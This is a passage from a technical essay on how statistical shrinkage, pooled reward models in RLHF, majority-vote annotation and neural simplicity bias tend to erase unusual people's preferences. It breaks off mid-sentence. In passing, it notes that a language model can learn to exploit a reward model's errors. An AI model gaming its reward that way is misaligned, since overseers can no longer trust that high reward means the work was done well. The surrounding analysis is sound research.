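One might suspect that the benefit of shrinkage depends on assuming a bell curve. Charles Stein showed that it doesn't. When estimating three or more quantities from independent, normally distributed readings, a suitable form of shrinkage has a lower expected total squared error than using each reading as it stands, whatever the true values are. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, review the simple version that Stein developed with James. For k people with readings Xᵢ, each with sampling variance 1, the estimate for person i is

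$$m + \left(1 - \frac{k-2}{S}\right)(X_i - m)$$

where m is any initial guess and S is the sum of the squared distances between the readings and m. The fraction (k − 2)/S does the job of B, but it comes from the data. If people are widely scattered, S is large and the estimates shrink only a little.

However, the guarantee covers the total error, not the error for each person. Efron and Morris took the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. Shrinking towards the group average reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players. One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was an unusually good hitter. Clemente started the season at .400 and then hit .346, but shrinkage predicted .290, slightly further from the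 truth than his early average.

In the worst case, shrinkage makes the expected error for one of the 18 players 4.60 times as large. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) points out that outliers also reduce the benefit to everyone else. An extreme reading increases S in the formula, which weakens the shrinkage for all the others.

Efron and Morris's remedy is the limited-translation estimator, which shrinks estimates as usual but never moves any one person's estimate by more than a fixed amount. One choice of limit reduces the worst case from 4.60 to 1.52 while keeping 80% of the savings. Clemente's prediction becomes .351, very close to his actual average.

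Thurman Munson's case was the reverse. He hit only .178 in his first 45 at-bats, then .316. Full shrinkage predicted .244, while the limited version predicted .218 because it gave his bad start more weight. Munson had the largest error under every method, and the limit made it larger. Any rule that gives extreme readings more weight will improve predictions for players like Clemente at the expense of players like Munson. Over all 18 players, a loose limit reduced the total error from 5.01 to about 4.5, but the tighter one that nearly got Clemente right increased it to about 5.8.

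The patient example shows the same trade-off. Suppose shrinkage may move the AI's estimate by at most 2 after one observation. The average error rises from 0.8 to about 1.2, but 88% of the benefit of shrinkage remains. For the patient three standard deviations out, the error falls from 5.92 to about 4.5. No patient's expected error can exceed 8, whereas without the limit, a patient six standard deviations out would have an expected error of 23.2. The limit seems worthwhile if a very large error about one patient is much worse than small errors about many.

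### Heavier tails and extra peaks

Instead of limiting the shift, the AI could drop the assumption that preferences follow a bell curve. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, use a formula that shows what this changes. If f(x) is how common a reading of x is across the population, and the noise variance is 1, the best estimate for a person with that reading is

$$x + \frac{f'(x)}{f(x)}$$

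The pull towards the average depends on the proportional rate at which readings become rarer at that point. Under a bell curve, this rate keeps rising with distance from the average, so the pull grows without limit. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, where extreme values are less rare, the rate eventually levels off or falls. The limited-translation rule corresponds to a rate that stays constant beyond some point.

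Suppose 95% of patients come from a group whose preferences have a standard deviation of 1, and 5% from a group with a standard deviation of 5. One observation again has noise variance 4. If the prior is a single bell curve with the same overall variance, a reading of 3 gives an estimate of 1.06 and a reading of 10 gives 3.5. With a prior that includes both groups, the estimates are 0.69 and 8.5, so ordinary readings shrink more and extreme ones less. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) argues that a single weight for everyone performs poorly when only a few values are large, and that each value also needs its own shrinkage term.

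Switching to a heavy-tailed prior does little to help someone who is moderately unusual. A patient whose one reading is 3 gets a lower estimate than before, because most people with that reading are typical. The prior also makes the AI more easily misled by extreme readings that are errors. If a nurse misrecords an ordinary patient's answer as 10, the AI will give that reading most of the weight in its estimate. The AI also has to learn the shape of the tail from the few people in it.

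Priors with more than one peak help when people fall into groups. If some patients want full alertness and others want deep sedation, a single bell curve pulls every estimate towards moderate sedation, which nobody wants. A two-peaked prior pulls each estimate towards the nearer group. With peaks at −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 1, a reading of 1 becomes an estimate of 1.93.

The people now at risk are those in neither group, such as the Toronto patient who had come to accept some fogginess. Koenker and Gu find that the worst-case error is unbounded under this two-peaked prior, because the prior can shift the estimate for someone far beyond either peak by any distance. A version that allows for such people has a worst-case error of about 1.67, compared with 1 for no shrinkage.

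An AI can also learn the shape of the population from the data. Mukherjee, Lebedeva and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Exploration and Co-Exploitation via Shared Structure in Multi-Task Bandits*, propose a model that allows several peaks, lopsided distributions and heavy tails. In their example, there are three diet plans, and the system knows only a person's age. Plan 2 is best for people with a low metabolism and Plan 3 for people with a high one, but middle-aged people are equally likely to have either. Plan 1 is never the best, but how well it works for someone reveals which metabolism they have. One observation can therefore be very informative if the population has two peaks and the system knows where they are.

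On simulated data, Mukherjee and colleagues' method did better than hierarchical baselines, especially when the baselines' assumptions about the population were wrong. The exact calculation requires a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of points at which the model evaluates the distribution, so they use an approximation.

### Ninety-eight yogurt buyers

Liu and Zhang compared several of these priors on real purchases. Their data record 98 shoppers' repeated choices among four brands of yogurt, along with the prices and newspaper advertisements at the time. They used each prior to predict each shopper's last three purchases from the earlier ones.

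A model that gave everyone the same tastes predicted the right brand 47.6% of the time. A hierarchical Bayes model with a single bell curve as its prior reached 74.5%, so most of the improvement came from letting people differ at all. Two more flexible priors, one with several peaks and one that learned the number of groups, both reached 73.5%. The extra flexibility didn't improve the predictions here, perhaps because 98 shoppers are too few to work out how tastes are distributed in the population.

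The best results came from TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had trained on millions of synthetic tables. Simple processes generated more of these tables than complicated ones did, so TabPFN has a simplicity prior of its own, but it concerns datasets in general and contains nothing about yogurt. When the table of purchases showed which shopper had made each one, TabPFN was right 77.2% of the time. (This was the best of 37 variants on the same test purchases, which probably flatters it somewhat.)

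| Purchases per shopper | Shoppers | Hierarchical Bayes | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 31 | 62.4% | 57.0% |
| 11–20 | 33 | 68.7% | 79.8% |
| 21–40 | 21 | 88.9% | 93.7% |
| More than 40 | 13 | 94.9% | 92.3% |

Liu and Zhang suggest that TabPFN does better in the middle of this range because bell-curve shrinkage distorts the estimates for atypical shoppers there. They don't test this directly by sorting shoppers by how unusual their tastes are, but they report that five of the 98 shoppers account for about 91% of the difference between the two methods in the probability given to the actual purchases. For the median shopper, there was almost no difference. We would expect this if the bell curve fitted most people well and a few very badly. But a more flexible prior should then have helped those few as well, and the two that Liu and Zhang tried did not improve the overall result, so the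 explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Before the first choice

All these methods need some data about the person or about other people facing the same choice. An AI that has just met a user has seen none of that user's choices, so its estimate comes entirely from the prior, which is known as the cold-start problem. In the shrinkage formula, n is zero and all the weight is on the population.

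In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) tried using a language model's general knowledge in place of data on other people. They gave the model a description of the choice and a short profile, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 commuting in second class, and asked how much she would pay to save an hour of travel. They used the answers to set the centre of a prior, which a Bayesian learner updated as the person made choices. They tested this on seven datasets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, with 100 test users in each.

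Before seeing any of a person's choices, the language model's prior was between 5 and 40 percentage points more accurate than a prior with no information. For trips in London, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 61.9%, but a hierarchical model that had learned from other Londoners' trips reached 78.3%. Arcanjo and colleagues fitted hierarchical models to surveys of different sizes to find how many people had to be surveyed before these models outperformed the language model's prior. The number was between about 6 and 40 by a measure that penalises misplaced confidence. By accuracy, it was at most about 6, except for beer, where it was about 65.

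Most of the value came from the model's knowledge of the task, not from the profile. The profile helped a lot with London trips and beer, but for credit cards, adding it reduced accuracy from 65.9% to 62.7%. The customer's age, gender and income may have led the model to a misleading stereotype.

The most worrying result for unusual people is that the model may be too confident about people's preferences. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked it for a plausible range for each preference. In a Swiss travel dataset, they had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the learner adapted to people's choices as fast as it did with their standard prior. In the patient example, a standard deviation 16 times too small would make the population average count for as much as 1,024 observations instead of four. A patient could refuse relief every day for two years and still influence the estimate less than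 that average.

This kind of overconfidence is easy to miss. Before the learner had seen any choices, the unwidened ranges gave 66.5% accuracy on the Swiss data, compared with 62.5% for the standard prior, but after six choices its probabilities had barely improved. Giving the learner the spread of preferences from a hierarchical model, while keeping the language model's averages, made it learn faster on six of the seven datasets. Arcanjo and colleagues report averages over all test users, so their results don't show how much atypical users benefited.

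### Do digital twins flatten people?

Some researchers give a language model information about a particular person and have it answer questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. If digital twins worked well, an AI could estimate a person's unusual preference without observing it.

Digital twins, which are language models given information about a person to imitate that person's answers, so far tell people apart poorly. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that twins' answers correlated only about 0.20 with those of the people they imitated, and were only modestly more accurate than the answers of a model with no personal information. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the accuracy figures as 0.748 with a person's full record, 0.746 with demographic facts alone and 0.734 with no personal information. The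 twins' answers also varied less than human answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) likewise found that twins' answers to questions about trust in health care clustered around the centre.

Twins can still score well, because most people's answers are close to the average. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared twins with a simple baseline that predicts the average human answer to each question for everyone. The baseline was more accurate in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In one dataset, the twins were 89.0% as accurate as people repeating their own earlier answers, while the baseline was 92.6% as accurate.

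Average accuracy can also hide errors about people at the extremes. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, one GPT-4 setup had an average error of 0.50. The error was about 1.1 for the quarter of people with the lowest scores and only about 0.2 for the quarter with the highest. Since most people in this sample scored high, GPT-4 would have produced this pattern if it had guessed a fairly high score for nearly everyone. It did much better when the researchers told it the person's trait scores, particularly for extraversion and neuroticism. So GPT-4 could sometimes portray an unusual person but had trouble recognising one from their posts.

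In Ahn and colleagues' analysis of the data from Peng's team, twins based on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro predicted individual differences no better than those based on GPT-4.1, though newer models may still do better than GPT-4. Simulations do carry some information about individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a comparison with 67,201 respondents to the Global Preference Survey, in which simulations matched individuals systematically but modestly.

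Making the twins vary more would probably make them less accurate. A predictor that knows little about a person should stay close to the average, which is all that shrinkage does. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, they should vary about a fifth as much as those answers. In the data from Peng's team, the twins varied about 63% as much. (Ahn and colleagues report the spread but don't make this comparison.) The twins therefore varied less than real people, but still more than their information about each person justified. Fine-tuning on human answers raised the spread to 93%, but it more than halved the twins' already small ability to predict how a person would depart from the average on a particular question.

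Another dataset gives a rough idea of how much weight a person's own answer deserves. About 2,000 people answered the same survey questions twice, typically four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variation around the average answer was stable and the rest was noise. Under the shrinkage formula, a single earlier answer to a question should get about 61% of the weight and the population average about 39%, so one relevant answer outweighs the common pattern on these questions.

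The answer has to be relevant to the preference in question. Only about a tenth of the stable variation came from a general tendency to answer higher or lower than other people. The rest was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. The twins had extensive records of people's answers to other questions, but they recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific variation. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%. One earlier remark by a patient about whether she wants a clear head may therefore be stronger evidence of her preference than hundreds of facts about her politics, personality and finances.

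## What happens when one reward model is fitted to everyone's feedback?

A person's earlier answers are good evidence of what that person wants, but only if the learner has a record of who gave them. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually discard that record and fit a single reward function to everyone's choices between pairs of replies. The resulting pooled reward model scores replies but has no variable for who is judging. It can favour what most people want even without a simplicity prior.

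Suppose a medical chatbot has two possible replies to a patient in severe pain. Reply A recommends stronger painkillers, and reply B recommends a lower dose that leaves the patient alert. If 80% of people pick A and 20% pick B, the noisy-choice formula fits best when

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

The penalty for describing an exception matters less as evidence accumulates, but this gap remains. A million more comparisons with the same split would still give ln 4.

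Very different populations can produce the same split. Perhaps 80% of people always want A and 20% always want B. Or perhaps everyone is torn, and each person picks A four times out of five. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give a way to measure what pooling loses in each case. Let z be the probability that a particular person prefers A, and let E stand for the average over people. A system that must choose one reply for everyone can satisfy at most

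$$\max(E z,\; 1 - E z)$$

of them, while a system that knows the person before it chooses can satisfy

$$E \max(z,\; 1 - z)$$

Suppose people chose answer A over answer B in 80% of the pooled comparisons. If each person chooses A 80% of the time, a shared model and a personal model can each predict at most 80% of choices. If instead 80% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, the shared model is still limited to 80%, but a personal model can reach 100%. The pooled data are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to work out how much a personal model would help.

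One might hope to be fairer to a divided population by giving each reply as often as people prefer it.

| How the chatbot replies | Majority satisfied | Minority satisfied | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| A four times out of five | 80% | 20% | 68% |
| Whichever reply the person prefers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Matching the split gives the minority their preferred answer some of the time, but always giving A satisfies more people overall. Barreto and colleagues make a similar point about a 51/49 split, where always giving the more popular answer fails 49% of people every time and sampling in proportion fails everyone about half the time.

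### From four to one to a million to one

After fitting the reward model, the developer trains the language model to give replies that earn high rewards. If nothing restrains this step, even a slim majority determines every reply. When 51% of people prefer A to B, A's reward is slightly higher, so the language model earns the most reward by giving A every time.

Developers usually add a restraint, partly because a reward model has errors that a language model can learn to exploit. They maximise

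$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\text{tuned model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The higher β is, the closer the tuned model stays to the starting model, even where moving further would increase the reward. Under the best trade-off, each reply's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies add up to 1.

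If A and B are equally likely before tuning, the tuned model favours A over B by odds of 4^(1/β) to 1. At β = 1 the odds are 4 to 1, the same as the split among people. At β = 0.5 they are 16 to 1, and at β = 0.1 they are about a million to 1. A 60/40 split becomes 58 to 1 at β = 0.1. The reward model represents the minority's share accurately in all these cases, so any loss of their reply comes from the tuning step.

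*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the KL penalty prevents a complete collapse, because every reply that had some probability under the starting model keeps some. But a probability of one in a million is of little use to a patient who wants to stay alert.

### Preference collapse

The even start was a convenient assumption. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the starting model favours one reply. Tuning multiplies the starting odds by the odds that come from the reward, so any imbalance in the starting model carries over. Suppose the starting model gives B 99 times out of 100. At β = 1, the tuned model still gives B about 96% of the time, although 80% of people prefer A. If the starting model never gives one of the replies, no reward can make the tuned model give it.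 Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, and stress that it can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

Preference collapse is a different problem from the majority default because it favours whatever the starting model favoured, which may be what the minority wants.

Xiao and colleagues measured how common lopsided starting odds are by generating pairs of replies with two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the starting model gave nearly all the probability to one reply, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible, since each added word lowers the probability of a text. If so, the result is better evidence about wordings than about opinions. A chatbot may be extremely unlikely to produce one particular long paragraph in favour of B and still recommend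 B often in other words.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many replies, which makes the tuned model match the split among people. The first version made OPT-1.3B produce gibberish, because most possible strings of words are meaningless and the bonus applied to them too. A version that applied the bonus only to plausible text brought Llama-2-7B's preferences 29% closer to the reward model's, and OPT-1.3B's 41% closer. Matching may not be the right aim, since it satisfied only 68% of people in the example.

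*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising average reward drives the collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. The two accounts are compatible, because the starting model's imbalance matters most when β is high and the reward gap matters most when β is low. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise reports that diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

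Gaps of a million to one occur in practice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) prompted models to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls produced the same one. For some prompts, the favourite led by more than 14 natural-log units, or odds of more than about 1.2 million to 1. The paper attributes this to training models to follow instructions, but doesn't single out pooled rewards as the cause.

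### Pell Grants and the Borda count

With only two replies, a reward model fitted to everyone's feedback gives the higher score to the one most people preferred. The result with many replies is less obvious, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works it out. The paper uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is judging or which criterion they have in mind.

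They prove that if the comparisons cover all pairs of replies equally often, the pooled model ranks replies by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another reply:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \text{average over } b \text{ of } P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Fitting one reward model to everyone's feedback can go badly when a minority has much more at stake. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. These customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. To use invented numbers, suppose that 80% of students each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% each gain 50. Mentioning it then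 helps by 9.2 units per student on average, but 80% of students would vote against it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover the order of average benefit even from unlimited comparisons, because each comparison records which reply someone prefers but not by how much. The pooled model does rank replies by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. The Pell Grants example doesn't meet that condition, because income affects the usefulness of that topic much more than the usefulness of the others.

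As a partial remedy, they trained reward models that output a range of possible rewards for each reply, with a wider range where judges disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some people had judged replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion each judgement used. An ordinary pooled model scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring replies by the bottom of the range cut this to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two percentage points. The range shows that people disagree about a reply, but not who holds which view. Scoring by the bottom of the range also comes close to giving a veto to whoever dislikes a reply most.

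### When the minority wins

Pooling feedback doesn't always favour the majority. Suppose the chatbot can recommend strong relief, moderate relief or no drugs, and 60% of the people judging rank them in that order. The other 40% put moderate relief first, no drugs second and strong relief last.

| Reply | Beats strong relief | Beats moderate relief | Beats no drugs | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
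| Strong relief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Moderate relief | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| No drugs | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Strong relief would beat either alternative in a head-to-head vote, but moderate relief gets the highest reward. Moderate relief seems a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who matches no real person particularly well. That is too pessimistic about this case, where 40% of people get their first choice, and it doesn't fit the two-reply case either, where the majority gets the reply it prefers.

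The 60% could overturn the result by pretending to rank moderate relief below no drugs. Moderate relief's Borda count would then drop to 40%, and strong relief would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives people an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Strength of feeling can also help a minority, if it makes people's choices more consistent. Suppose 60% of people lean only slightly towards A and pick it 55% of the time, while 40% care a great deal about B and pick it 95% of the time. The pooled model fits the average, and A's share of the picks is

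$$0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.35$$

so B gets the higher reward although most people prefer A. One person who always picks B cancels out ten who pick A 55% of the time. But this is also the limit of a person's influence, since nobody can pick B more than 100% of the time. Someone who would find A unbearable counts no more than someone with a small but perfectly steady preference for B.

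By the same arithmetic, the Pell Grant topic could win. If the high-income students hardly care and avoid it only 55% of the time, while the low-income students choose it 95% of the time, it wins 55% of comparisons overall. Siththaranjan and colleagues' example works only if the majority answers consistently about something that barely affects them. This is plausible for a question like "which reply is more useful to you?", where a slight preference is easy to notice. Still, how far pooling neglects a minority depends on how noisy the majority's answers are as well as on the size of each group.

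Whether an intense minority should win is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Averaging known individuals

Recording each person's answers separately doesn't preserve individual preferences if the system merges them at the end. The Moral Machine project asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Other researchers then proposed inferring a list of weights for each participant, such as how much a pedestrian's age matters, and averaging the lists.

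Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this averaging in a population with two groups, each of which agrees internally. By their formulas, the more often the groups disagree, the further the minority's share of wins in those disputes falls below its share of the population. A 20% minority wins 19.6% of disputes if the groups disagree about a sixth of all cases, 15.6% if they disagree about half, and only 6% if they disagree about five-sixths.

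These figures are based on both groups reporting honestly. If each group instead reports whatever weights serve it best, the majority can cancel out the minority's report by exaggerating in the opposite direction. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the groups reach a stable pair of reports, the majority wins every dispute. Letting a randomly chosen person decide each case would give the minority its 20% and remove the reason to lie, but it has serious drawbacks, including that a single eccentric could decide who lives.

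### Dissent that looks like carelessness

A pooled model's overall accuracy can hide its errors about the minority. Most measurements of these errors come from research on offensive language, where people disagree a lot. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) compared a model of individual annotators with a baseline that ignored who they were. Modelling individuals improved predictions of their ratings and of the targeted group's ratings, each by 22%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped annotators by how often they agreed with one another. This worked better than using majority labels or modelling each annotator separately, as one would expect if a model learns an unusual view better from the combined ratings of the people who share it.

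Many datasets make this worse because they keep only the majority's label for each pair before the reward model is fitted. If three people judge each pair, B wins only when at least two of them prefer it. In an 80/20 population this happens about 10% of the time, which halves the minority's share. The fitted reward gap grows from 1.39 to 2.15, and at β = 0.1 the odds against B after tuning rise from a million to 1 to over two billion to 1.

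The labels also depend heavily on who votes. In a corpus that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, the two experts who judged each item disagreed on 50.1% of items, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determined half the labels.

One reason for majority voting is that some dissent is error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts that three annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, and only hypothesises that its findings extend to reward models. It notes that a 2–1 split might just mean that one annotator misread the post. Asking the same people again would help, since a careless person will often change their answer and a dissenter won't. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes such a test to separate inconsistency in individuals' answers from consistent differences between people.

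Quality filters that skip this step can delete a minority altogether. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, want to use ordinary users' choices but need to remove people who click at random. They show each user replies from a stronger and a weaker model and infer attentiveness from how often the user picks the stronger one. In their formula, this rate lies between 50% for a random clicker and the population's average for a fully attentive user. Suppose the average is 70%. Someone who carefully picks the stronger model only 30% of the time, perhaps because the "weaker" one writes more plainly, falls below this range, and the closest fit is a random clicker. Cai and Li don't discuss such users, though they suggest dividing users into clusters when their average preferences differ.

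Researchers can find a minority without knowing in advance that it exists. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) had a crowd answer the same questions and calculated which people tended to agree. Their method gives each person a weight, which is high for people who follow the crowd's main pattern and low or negative for people who regularly go against it. They tested it on 150 simulated users of a hopping robot, 110 of whom wanted it to run forward and 40 to jump high. The weights fell into two clusters that matched these groups. When the researchers then inferred each group's preferences separately, about 1% of the labels inferred for the minority were wrong, and none of those for the majority were.

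After further training, the robot could run and jump at the same time. The users no longer disagreed about its behaviour, so the method found only one group. This didn't harm the simulated users, because both groups were getting what they wanted. But patients who differ only about how they want to die would also look like a single group if none of the questions were about dying. The method also requires every user to answer every question, and it needs identifiers that public datasets typically lack.

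In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually detailed data on how people disagree about language models' replies. They had 25 people rate each of 750 replies to open-ended requests and compare 500 pairs. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well for the replies that divided people most. Part of this drop is probably an artefact. When people are evenly divided over a pair, its two replies have nearly equal average ratings, so any model has less difference to predict. The comparison also uses the average rating, so it doesn't measure how badly reward models predict the minority's ratings.

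### Why familiar replies score well

The majority gains an advantage from how developers combine people's picks, but the picks themselves may also favour the ordinary. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to pick replies that an untuned language model considers more probable, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Whether this typicality bias is a taste or a mistake, annotators share it, so collecting more data doesn't remove it.

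A weak bias can have a large effect. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the starting model is twice as likely to give the familiar one, and people pick it 55% of the time. The reward gap is 0.2. At β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the familiar reply by 7.4, making it about 15 times as likely as the other.

Typicality bias could hurt someone who wants something unusual even if no annotator objects to what they want. For example, few people have written replies that help a patient plan for a lucid last week of life, so such a reply may read a little strangely, and annotators may prefer a more conventional one about comfort.

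### Is time a river?

If pooled rewards and typicality bias are as strong as these calculations suggest, tuned models should repeat themselves. Jiang and colleagues report that they do, after giving 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and sampling 50 replies to each request. They measured how similar the replies were on a scale where 1 means identical in content. In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's replies had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly answered that time is a river, and a smaller cluster said it is a weaver.

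Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues made the comparison too easy by using pairs of replies to unrelated requests as the reference point. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than those pairs. A fairer reference is pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8. Ordinary pairs exceed it two to three times as often, so some repetition remains, but less than the original figures suggest.

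When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors included a river. The rest used many less common ideas, including pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Rewording the request brought out more of these minority answers. Across 12 topics, the strongest rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable replies from 48% to about 35%.

Neither study shows that the models are more uniform than people. People have compared time to a river since ancient times, and perhaps 80% of people would do it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this with a small group of paid participants, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

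It is also unclear how much of the repetition comes from pooled rewards. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning on examples preserved diversity but training on preferences reduced it. But another study it cites traced a model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data, a cause unrelated to pooling. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* adds that the stage at which diversity falls varies between model families, and that some models are more varied than the people they are meant to imitate.

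### What a simplicity prior would add

The effect of tuning is easy to compare with a simplicity prior if we write it in bits. In the 80/20 example, the tuned model's odds are

$$\log_2 \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log_2 \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} + \frac{2}{\beta}$$

where P₀ is the starting model. The last term comes from the headcount, since log₂ 4 is 2. It is 2 bits at β = 1 and 20 bits at β = 0.1, and it would be the same for a learner with no interest in simplicity. Voting among annotators, discarding dissenters as careless, and ranking by Borda count also work independently of any simplicity prior.

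A simplicity prior could enter through the starting model. If B takes 10 more bits to describe than A and the starting model's probabilities reflect this, A gains another 10 bits. That is five times the effect of the headcount at β = 1 and half of it at β = 0.1. Typicality bias would then add the same advantage a second time.

A preference for simple rewards can also work against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues' analysis includes a small penalty on large rewards, which amounts to a prior that rewards are close to zero. This penalty shrinks the gap between A and B below ln 4, so the tuned model stays closer to its starting odds.

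The effect on exceptions is different when the request identifies the person, as when a patient writes that she wants to keep a clear head. The reward model can then learn a condition, such as "prefer B for patients who say this", though a simplicity prior penalises the added length. Suppose the condition takes 30 bits to state and everyone answers consistently. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, the condition saves 0.72 bits per comparison, so it shortens the total description after 42 comparisons. For a group that makes up one in 1,000 people, this takes about 2,600 comparisons, of which only two or three come from the group. The dataset that Xiao and colleagues used has 112,000 training comparisons, enough for a learner that weighed bits in this way to include both conditions. A patient who doesn't mention her wish would still get the majority's reply.

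## Do neural networks lose rare cases because they prefer simple patterns?

A learner that penalised description length would add a condition for one patient in 1,000 once it had seen about 2,600 comparisons. But reward models are usually neural networks, and developers don't normally train these with such a penalty. They adjust the network's weights until its outputs fit the training data. A large network can usually fit the data in a vast number of ways, and the risk to unusual preferences depends on which of these training tends to find.

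### What networks compute before training

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes everything the network does, and there are 2^128 such strings. They set the weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded the resulting strings. Simple strings came up far more often than complex ones, with a probability of roughly

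$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

This is the formula for a simplicity prior, where K(f) estimates the description length of the string f.

A string is "simple" here if a compression method related to the one in zip files can shorten it a lot. A network that always answers "relief" produces 128 identical bits, which is about the simplest string possible. In an ideal code, identifying the input where a single exception occurs would add about 7 bits, making that string about 128 times less likely. (This calculation is not from the paper.) But a network whose answer depends only on the first input, with "relief" for one half of all inputs and "alertness" for the other, is also very simple. Scattered exceptions therefore add much more complexity than a large group with one clear marker.

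Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2^64 functions fit the training half perfectly, so picking one at random would do no better than chance on the other half. The networks did much better than chance when the correct function was simple. Starting from larger random weights weakened their preference for simplicity and made their performance on simple functions much worse. Networks with the stronger preference usually learned a function simpler than the correct one, which is the kind of error that would hurt people with unusual wants.

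Mingard and colleagues' analysis differs from the code that lists exceptions to a common default because it assigns zero probability to any function that gets even one training example wrong. The network therefore doesn't give up any fit for simplicity, and its preference for simple functions affects only inputs it hasn't seen. If the training data include a patient who refuses relief, the network learns her refusal, but it may still predict that the next patient like her wants relief.

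Mingard and colleagues found similar patterns in networks that classify images, though these networks were too large for the full calculation. They also think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that arise during training, which don't show up in networks with random weights.

### Shape, colour and watermarks

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether trained networks behave like two-part codes. The networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determined the answer, but its colour usually matched the answer too and was easier to learn. The networks relied on colour when they had few examples and switched to shape when they had more.

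By the logic of a two-part code, the switch should come when the number of examples reaches

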